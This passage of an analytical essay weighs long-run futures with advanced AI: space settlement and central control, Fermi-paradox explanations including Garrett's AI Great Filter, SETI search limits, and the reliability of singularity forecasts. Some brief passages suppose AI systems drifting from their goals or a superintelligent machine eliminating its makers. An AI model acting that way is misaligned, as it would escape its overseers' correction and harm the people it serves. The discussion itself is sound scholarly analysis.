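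Whether breakaway star systems matter depends on how easy it is to attack a neighbouring star. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. If he is right, a breakaway system would stay a small local exception, and the groups that settled the galaxy first could keep their territory indefinitely. Borders in a galaxy with many independent powers would also be permanent, so history could become very stable without a singleton. If attack is easier, one aggressive system could spread before news of it reached the centre.

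The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. Crossing the galaxy in steps of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations, and a 1% reproductive advantage in each would compound to a factor of about 10^43. With steps of 10,000 light years, the same advantage would compound over only ten generations, to about 10%. *Space races* makes this objection to Hanson's model, in which settlers travel short distances and selection has many generations to work.

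Who controls the first ships may therefore matter more than how strong any later government is. If an authority controls them, its rules can spread as fast as the settlers do, but if independent groups leave first at close to the speed of light, nobody can overtake them. Hanson's model suggests there might be time to prevent this, because in two cases he worked out, colonists shaped by selection wait to launch until growth at home has slowed. But the first colonists wouldn't yet have gone through that selection, so they might leave much earlier.

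### Stagnation or managed growth

Lasting central control would determine who makes the rules, but not how fast the economy grows. A government that feared for its power might restrict research, because new inventions are one of the main reasons established regimes fall. Growth would then stop long before reaching any physical limit.

But Bostrom points out that a singleton could also allow novelty and step in only when something became dangerous. In the earlier example, where groups grow at 30% and 27% a year, a tax that slowed the faster groups to 27% would keep the balance between them. After a century, the economy would be about a tenth of the size that the faster groups could have reached. A singleton would have no rival to make such a loss potentially fatal.

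### Evidence for each side

Competition would look more likely to win if AI systems with looser rules kept displacing stricter ones, even where buyers understood the difference and governments tried to prevent it. It would also look more likely if systems that learned for years drifted from their goals despite regular checks against the original version, or if self-sufficient space settlements were founded that no government could inspect.

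Developers could provide evidence that control can last by accurately predicting how an AI would behave over years of learning and across thousands of copies. Rival countries could provide more by verifying each other's military AI well enough to rely on a treaty. A lead that no other country could close would make control more likely, but it wouldn't show that control could last.

History could still help if researchers separated real collapses from changes of ruler, as Kemp hopes to do, and then compared states that had strong neighbours with states that had few or none. If the isolated states lasted much longer, rivals were probably the main danger, which a singleton would avoid. If they failed just as often, the causes were mostly internal, and a singleton would face them too.

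## What the absence of visible civilisations shows

No human civilisation has lived with advanced machines for thousands of years, but civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy may have. If such civilisations tend to reach the same outcome, some may have reached it long ago. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each should produce many civilisations, yet nobody has found a sign of one. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues "Where are they?" in 1950.

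The absence of visible civilisations is hardest to reconcile with runaway growth. A civilisation that kept growing would eventually need the energy of other stars. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years. The galaxy is over ten billion years old, so an expanding civilisation with even a small head start on us should already be here.

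Such a civilisation should also be visible from other galaxies, because it would turn starlight into waste heat. Kardashev called a civilisation that uses the energy of a galaxy Type III. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) cites a 2015 survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no Type III civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. This is a weak limit, because the survey would have missed a civilisation using a tenth of the starlight.

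Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever stops dead matter from turning into an expanding civilisation. If the filter lies in our past, life or intelligence hardly ever arises, but if it lies in our future, most civilisations like ours fail or stop growing. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that there may be no single filter, only the poor odds of surviving for long in a dangerous universe.

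### Burning out or staying small

Wong and Bartlett place the barrier to becoming a visible civilisation in our future. In their account, civilisations either burn out or give up growth for stability. Neither outcome would be visible to us, regardless of how many civilisations take each path. Lifetimes would fall into two groups, very short for those that burn out and much longer for those that stop growing in time. It might be impossible to become a Type III civilisation, though they don't rule out a rare route.

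A civilisation that stayed small could be very hard to notice. In three of the ten futures in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Earth's atmosphere would look the same to a distant telescope as it did before farming, despite extensive technology. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find this "sustainability solution" to the Fermi paradox compelling.

Any explanation of this kind has to hold almost without exception. If a million civilisations had arisen and 99% of them went silent, 10,000 would remain, and one expanding civilisation could fill the galaxy. Nearly every civilisation that chose a steady state would have to stop anyone from breaking away. Burnout fits the silence better because it is supposed to be unavoidable. But the argument for burnout depends on a theory of human cities, and Wong and Bartlett accept that cities may be peculiar to life on Earth.

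### AI as the cause of short lifetimes

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes a more specific filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. He argues that civilisations develop dangerous AI before they can settle other planets. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent machine might get rid of its makers because they use up energy and space. A civilisation spread over several planets could survive such a disaster on one of them, but settling other planets may take centuries, while developing dangerous AI may take only decades.

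He tests this with the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the number of suitable planets per star, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the average time L for which a civilisation stays detectable. Garrett puts the astronomical factors at about 0.1 together and, optimistically, the biological and technological ones at another 0.1. That gives

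N = 0.01·L

If L is 100 to 200 years, only one or two civilisations are detectable at any time, which would explain why nobody has found them.

Short lifetimes fit the silence in this calculation, but so do many other assumptions. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer far smaller values for the chances of life and intelligence. If those factors came to one in a million instead of 0.1, N would be only 0.1 even if civilisations lasted a million years, so explaining the silence would not require anything to destroy them.

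The standard objection is that an AI that replaced its makers could expand in their place. Garrett himself writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. An AI that killed its makers would explain why we see no biological aliens, but not why we see no machines. A war that destroyed both sides would explain both absences, but such wars would have to happen almost everywhere. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that a civilisation with advanced AI and automated industry would have good reasons to send out at least a few quiet probes, for example to preserve knowledge or observe rare life. It rejects the view that a rational AI would never expand, because what is rational depends on the AI's goals.

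Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests instead that civilisations may last very long but soon become invisible to us. He assumes that we can detect a technology only until it has improved about a millionfold, which takes 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 25 years, a civilisation stays detectable for about 500 years. If AI shortens the doubling time to one year, it stays detectable for only 20 years. Searches would therefore tend to find civilisations whose technology improves slowly.

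Garrett's two papers use the same equation and the same 0.01. Only the meaning of L has changed, from how long a civilisation survives to how long we could notice it, so the silence doesn't show which explanation is right. The later explanation fits radio well, since people replaced a few powerful transmitters with billions of weak ones within 50 years. It is less convincing for a civilisation that uses most of a galaxy's energy, because better technology doesn't eliminate waste heat.

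### Expanding civilisations that are still far away

Runaway expansion could also be common enough to eventually fill the universe and still not have reached us. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop only when they meet one another. Quiet civilisations don't expand, don't last, or don't change their surroundings much.

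The argument starts from how early in the universe's history we seem to have appeared. Suppose that advanced life requires n "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all in a time T is proportional to T^n. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are here now, because they would soon fill the universe, and a civilisation like ours can arise only in space that nobody has taken.

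The model has three parameters.

- **The number of hard steps, n.** If life completes several hard steps in time, the steps and the time left at the end should all be about equally long on average. Earth has a habitable span of about 5.4 billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
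- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** They assume that the present date is a typical time for one to begin, whether or not our descendants become one.
- **The speed of expansion.** We see no grabby civilisations, so they probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

The reason for the last inference is that fast expansion leaves little time to see it coming. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, we could watch a civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at a tenth of the speed of light for nine billion years before it arrived. If it spread at nine tenths of the speed of light, we could watch it for only about 110 million years.

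With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. But these civilisations are so far apart that each eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

In the model, silence is compatible with runaway expansion but isn't evidence for such expansion, because Hanson and colleagues used the silence to estimate how fast civilisations expand. The evidence for it is our early arrival, which is uncertain. We may not be very early if advanced life can't arise around small, long-lived stars. Even with n at 6, if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, our date could fall in about the earliest tenth of arrival dates, which would be only a mild coincidence.

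### Why an empty galaxy is unsurprising

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the absence of visible civilisations was never much of a paradox. Most people who use the Drake equation put in a single best guess for each factor, which hides how small some factors might be.

Suppose the galaxy has ten billion habitable planets, and we think life is equally likely to start on one in ten of them or on one in 10^15. Averaging the two rates gives about one in 20, or 500 million planets with life. But there is a 50% chance that life is so rare that the galaxy almost certainly has no other living planet, so an empty galaxy would not be surprising despite the high average.

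The same thing happens when no single factor is extreme. In an example by Sandberg and colleagues, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for all nine, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4×10^−44. If we allow for the uncertainty in each factor, the chance that it has none is 21%.

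They then assigned a range to each real factor. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain, because nobody knows how often chemistry turns into life. The average N is 27 million, but there is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they instead combined values from published estimates, those chances were 30% and 10%.

The table shows how different observations change their estimates.

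| Observation | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Median share of suitable planets with life | Median lifetime L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars | 53% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 3×10^−6 | 450,000 years |
| No Type III civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 4×10^−19 | 900,000 years |
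| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 3×10^−38 | 1 million years |

The absence of visible civilisations greatly lowers the estimate of how often life arises but hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations last (L), because the origin of life could be rarer by hundreds of orders of magnitude, whereas the range for L covers only eight. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the absence is very weak evidence that we will soon die out. This conclusion depends on their judgement of how little we know about the origin of life, but it would hold even if that judgement were wrong by a wide margin. It would change only if the uncertainty about life and intelligence shrank below about seven orders of magnitude, or if the share of civilisations that become detectable were also extremely uncertain.

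### How little anyone has searched

The absence of radio signals is especially weak evidence. Wright and colleagues calculated that large radio searches had covered a fraction of the possible positions, frequencies, signal strengths and other properties comparable to a hot tub's worth of water out of all Earth's oceans. One well-known search couldn't have ruled out one-megawatt transmitters spaced about a light year apart throughout space.

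Coverage has since grown, but very unevenly. *A SETI Survey of the Vela Region using the Murchison Widefield Array* (2020) covered about 2×10^−16 of the range, or 270 cubic metres of ocean. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, are looking for signals from places where an observer would see Earth pass in front of the Sun. Their pilot study found none, and the full survey will cover the equivalent of only 7 to 40 litres.

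Searches of individual stars give clearer limits. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) reports about 100 million candidate signals from the direction of more than 70,000 stars, and people made all of those signals. At most one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years has a transmitter that Margot's team could detect and that always points at Earth. To be detectable at that distance, a transmitter would have to be over 2,000 times as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo, the strongest that people have built. If the same limit applied to 100 billion stars, the galaxy could still have six million such transmitters.

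Most searches look for signals with a very narrow range of frequencies, which nature doesn't produce. Human technology increasingly spreads its signals over a wide range, so these searches could miss a civilisation like ours. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked for wideband signals and found no convincing transmitter. But for a typical star, the search could detect only emissions at least a million times stronger than Earth's, so it would probably have missed even a civilisation that used a thousand times as much energy as we do.

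No one has thoroughly searched the solar system for small machines. Wright and colleagues point out that most places on Earth show no obvious sign of people, although people can reach almost any of them within days. So the absence of alien cities on Earth doesn't rule out quiet probes that an AI might send.

### How much the silence should change our minds

The evidence against visible expansion is much stronger than the evidence against radio transmitters, but it still has to be weighed against the chance that no other civilisation arose. One view is that nearly all civilisations burn out or stay small. Another is that enough of them expand that we would see them if any had arisen within range. If we are alone, we would see no other civilisations whichever view is correct.

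Suppose there is a 50% chance that we are alone, close to Sandberg and colleagues' estimate. We would then be certain to see no other civilisations if they all burn out or stay small, and 50% likely to see none if they expand visibly. Seeing none therefore doubles the odds in favour of burnout or staying small, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 18%. If we had been 99% sure that others had arisen, the odds would rise a hundredfold, and 10% would become 92%. A reader with no strong opinion about how easily life begins should therefore become only modestly more confident in burnout or staying small. The possibility of grabby civilisations that we can't see yet makes the shift smaller still.

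The silence also has little bearing on growth in the first centuries after human-level AI. A civilisation's energy use could grow 20-trillionfold from our present level, to the whole output of its star, and we wouldn't detect it in a survey of other galaxies. Runaway growth, one faster era and slow growth are all compatible with the silence if expansion stops close to home.

### What a detection would change

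Finding simple life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth would be bad news. It would suggest that life starts easily, which would remove the most likely explanation for an empty galaxy and make a barrier in our future more probable. Later steps, such as the evolution of complex cells or intelligence, could still be the rare ones.

Finding a galaxy that glows with waste heat would show that some civilisations expand enormously, contrary to Wong and Bartlett's suggestion that Type III civilisations may be out of reach. Finding a quiet civilisation in our own galaxy would suggest that such expansion is rare. In Hanson and colleagues' model, we should expect one there now only if quiet civilisations last about a million years and fewer than one in ten million of them becomes grabby, which would make our descendants' chances of expanding look very poor.

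A single discovery could easily mislead us, because some civilisations are easier to find than others. Wong and Bartlett expect those close to burnout to be the most noticeable, since they change their planets fastest. In Garrett's later model, slow-growing civilisations are more likely to be found because they stay detectable for longer. Finding a planet in crisis would therefore show that burnout can happen, but astronomers would need several more discoveries to judge how common it is.

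## How far such long-range predictions can be trusted

Anyone forecasting the next thousand years has to start from our own past, because we have no other civilisation to learn from. Some forecasters look for a pattern in history's major turning points. Others compare AI with a few earlier revolutions, or build a model and extend it far beyond its data.

### Timelines of milestones

The best-known timeline is the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Each point is a milestone, such as the wheel, the printing press or the telephone. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps that shrink from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to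 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed a related list of 28 milestones, which runs from the Big Bang to the internet. He converted each gap into a rate, the number of milestones per year, and found that

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the year. This is a hyperbola, and R², which equals 1 for a perfect fit, is 0.999. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled a similar series, whose curve reaches infinity in 2027. Both dates are close to that of the 1960 population forecast. Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2029. He thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which change will gradually slow.

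The formula implies that each milestone comes about halfway between the previous one and 2029. The last milestone on the list, the internet and the human genome, dates from 1995, so the next four should have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. No rule determines what counts as a milestone, so an enthusiast could fill all four places with advances in AI, while a sceptic could count the whole of AI as one.

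### How a steady pace can look like acceleration

Suppose major events have happened at a constant rate of one a year for 100,000 years. A chronicler remembers recent events in detail and distant ones only in outline, so she lists one event for each tenfold step back in time.

| Listed event | Years ago | Years to the next listed event | Events left out in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 90,000 | 89,999 |
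| B | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,999 |
| C | 1,000 | 900 | 899 |
| D | 100 | 90 | 89 |
| E | 10 | | |

Every gap is nine tenths of the event's age, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Milestones appear to come a thousand times faster at the end than at the start, and the line points to a singularity in the chronicler's own time, whenever she lives.

In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly writes that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. The Washington Monthly writer Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to his own day and found that inventions as important as those on the chart should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil (2006) called this extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* and said the charts show only that milestones have come faster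 over time. If so, they don't show how much time is left before the singularity.

Korotayev's method is better in this respect because he estimates the date from the data instead of assuming it is the present. But moving the date by a few decades makes no visible difference to the position of events thousands of years ago, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. His formula gives 2030, 2003 and 2042 when applied separately to the last three gaps on the list.

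Kurzweil's main defence is that the line doesn't depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they showed the same acceleration. This would be strong evidence if the errors in the lists were independent. But people who live at the same time all know more about recent events than ancient ones, and combining their lists doesn't remove this shared bias.

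Another problem is that some of the lists behind the chart count the present as an event. The *Britannica* list has nothing between the arrival of modern humans 100,000 years ago and the present, so its last gap is 99,999 years. Because that gap is almost as long as the event's age, the point automatically falls near the line.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled the lists, writes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also wonders whether the acceleration might be an illusion. Someone once told him he should have included Facebook, and he asks whether people a thousand years from now will even know what the internet was.

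Physical measurements are a better test because they don't require a choice of milestones. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, estimates that hunter-gatherers used about 0.2 kilowatts of power per person, early farmers 0.6, people in early industrial societies 1.6, and people today 2.6 on average. By his dates, energy use per person grew by about 0.0004% a year before farming, 0.01% between farming and industry, and 0.24% since. So the long acceleration is probably real, although four estimates are too few and too rough to show whether it was smooth or came in jumps. Chaisson doubts that anyone can accurately predict evolutionary events, even in principle. As Eden notes, he accepts that change is accelerating but sees no reason to think the next step will matter more than earlier ones.

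### The same milestones on an S-curve

Modis thinks every natural process that seems to grow exponentially turns out to follow an S-curve. To apply this to his 28 milestones, he assumed they were all equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means a bigger change. He fitted the changes with an exponential and with the bell-shaped curve that describes the rate of growth along an S-curve. The table shows the dates of the next five milestones under each fit.

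| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential curve rises with the number of milestones, not with time, so each gap between milestones is about half the one before. On that curve, milestones should have been six days apart by 2022, with infinite change less than a year later. On the S-curve, the pace of change peaked in the mid-1990s, and the baby-boom generation will have seen more change than any generation before or after it.

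The exponential has clearly failed, but its failure doesn't show that the S-curve is right. Modis admits that the S-curve fitted the past only slightly better. His main evidence for it was that no obvious candidate for the 29th milestone had appeared by 2012, and AI's progress since then has made this much less convincing.

S-curve forecasts also have a mixed record. Using data up to 1988, Modis forecast that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of deaths in the United States, and later figures confirmed this. But he also expected US internet use to level off at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, put actual use at about 92% and still rising.

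A ceiling is very hard to estimate before growth has begun to slow. Modis calculates that an S-curve stays within 15% of an exponential until it reaches about 13% of its ceiling. He infers that a trend that has just begun to transform society can grow only about seven to fourteen times larger. But a trend that shows no sign of slowing could grow a million times larger. In his own population forecasts, the S-curve he fitted to the twentieth century was already levelling off, while the one he fitted to the years since Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people.

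In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says he had already made the same point about S-curves. He argues that each technology levels off but a new one then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He also objects that Modis's examples of car accidents, AIDS and national output aren't information technologies. Modis answers that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Both may be right, since they mainly disagree about how high the larger curve goes. The physical limits of computing are better evidence on that question than the shape of growth so far.

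### Two or three revolutions

Comparing AI with earlier revolutions avoids long lists of milestones, but it leaves very few cases. Hanson's two economic transitions made growth about 250 and 60 times faster. If we treat the logarithms of these numbers as random draws from a single bell curve, the next speed-up has an even chance of being between 36-fold and 420-fold. The 90% range, from a 20-fold slowdown to a 300,000-fold speed-up, is almost useless. For an economy that doubles every 15 years, it means the new doubling time could be anything from 26 minutes to 300 years. Even this calculation assumes that there will be another transition and that it will resemble the first two.

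Forecasters also choose their cases with hindsight. Hanson counts two economic transitions, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, two of them still to come, and Modis lists 28 milestones. Writing, printing and modern science could each count as a revolution or as part of a longer one. Forecasters usually omit bursts of growth that faded, such as that of Song-dynasty China. These omissions make a promising start seem more likely to lead to lasting change.

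Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think that research on such long periods still lacks an agreed method. Expert surveys may not solve this problem, because the experts may have absorbed the theories that the surveys are meant to test. In one well-known set of surveys about human-level AI, about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators.

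### Innovations against bottlenecks

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's long-run effects are mostly about history and philosophy, not the technology. They reduce the possible paths to a comparison of how fast innovations grow and how fast bottlenecks grow, where bottlenecks are the problems that innovations must overcome.

- If B is greater than I, each advance takes more effort than the last, and progress stagnates.
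- If B equals I, new ideas keep pace with new problems, and growth is steady.
- If B is less than I, each advance makes the next one easier, and the result is a singularity, which they use loosely to mean runaway progress.

They don't expect any of these conditions to be permanent. A civilisation could progress rapidly for decades, slow down when it runs into hard problems, and speed up again after solving them.

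Fisher and Severini's model is too simple to forecast anything, since it has no unit for measuring bottlenecks. However, it closely resembles the condition that decides whether automated research keeps accelerating on fixed hardware. In that condition, the returns to research effort (λ) correspond to innovations, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β) corresponds to bottlenecks. Economists have estimated both from real data, and although the estimates are poor, better data could improve them. Fisher and Severini therefore go too far when they say that scientific proof can't settle which path is more likely.

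In this model, as in Roodman's, steady growth would be a coincidence unless something kept the opposing forces in balance. A rising number of researchers helped balance them in the twentieth century, but that balance may not last after human-level AI.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that long-range predictions of history were impossible in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know. Anyone who could describe next century's physics in full would already have that physics. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper argued that this applies to machines as well as people, because no calculating machine can predict its own future results.

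The argument is strong against predictions of particular ideas, but much weaker against predictions of rates. An engineer in 1975 could forecast that chips would keep doubling in density every two years without knowing how later engineers would achieve it. That forecast held for decades, though keeping up the pace took a rapidly growing number of researchers. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as what will happen to prices if a harvest fails. Most of the growth models make predictions of this kind, showing what follows if λ is larger than β, or if machines can do every task.

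Popper's argument still applies indirectly to rates, because whether a rate continues depends on what remains to be discovered, and nobody can be sure that a better way of making chips exists before someone finds it. He therefore distinguished laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. One of his examples was population growth, which he said could change within a decade after continuing for thousands of years, and it began to slow soon afterwards.

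### The record over decades

Past forecasts provide surprisingly little evidence about how much to trust new ones. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, and few gave a probability. In most cases he also had no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or obvious. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published his study, planned to keep making numerical long-range forecasts about its own work so that it could eventually measure their accuracy.

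Kurzweil's record illustrates these problems. In 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86%, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Even if 86% were reliable, it would mean little without knowing how well a simpler method would have done. If assuming that computers would keep getting cheaper and faster had produced 80% correct answers, his theory would have added little. In 2005 he also forecast that by 2014 the world would make twenty years' worth of progress at the pace of 2000, which can't be checked because progress has no agreed unit.

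Some of his other forecasts were clear enough to judge. In 2003 he expected that within five to ten years drugs would be available that let people eat as much as they like without gaining weight, but they weren't. In 2005 he expected machines in the 2020s that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and no such machine exists. But in his first book, written in the 1980s, he expected machine intelligence to become indistinguishable from human intelligence by 2050, which looks far more plausible now than it did then.

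Other forecasters have done no better. Starting from the growth of coal production, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In a 2013 statistical study of technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses would. Most such studies cover a few decades at most. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and even a perfect record over twenty years would be weak evidence of skill over a period fifty times as long.

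### Why forecast at all?

Some economists respond by forecasting only short periods. Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his analysis of AI's economic effects to ten years. That limit is reasonable for a study of wages or productivity, but some decisions, such as how to divide resources in space, could have effects for much longer. Someone who makes such a decision without a forecast will probably assume the future will be like the recent past.

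Kurzweil calls this habit the "intuitive linear" view, and his best example is the human genome. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the genome when they were asked to read all of it within fifteen years. At that pace, the job would have taken 10,000 years. If the pace doubled every year, they would finish in the fourteenth year. The example shows that assuming a constant pace can be as serious a mistake as assuming acceleration, though it doesn't show that all technologies accelerate.

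Steady growth is also a much bolder assumption than it sounds. Karnofsky argues that growth can't continue at today's pace for another 10,000 years. Anyone who accepts this expects the pace to change, and needs a theory of how it will.

Rough models can help forecasters judge which paths are more likely, even when the models can't give dates. For example, if new evidence lowered the estimated returns ratio, a software explosion would look less likely relative to the other paths. Forecasters can also check whether a conclusion holds across several models, as the eventual end of exponential growth does.

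A ranking of possible paths can include only those that someone has thought of. The 1960 population model, for example, did not allow for rich families choosing to have fewer children. Forecasters should therefore assign substantial probability to paths that none of their models describes.
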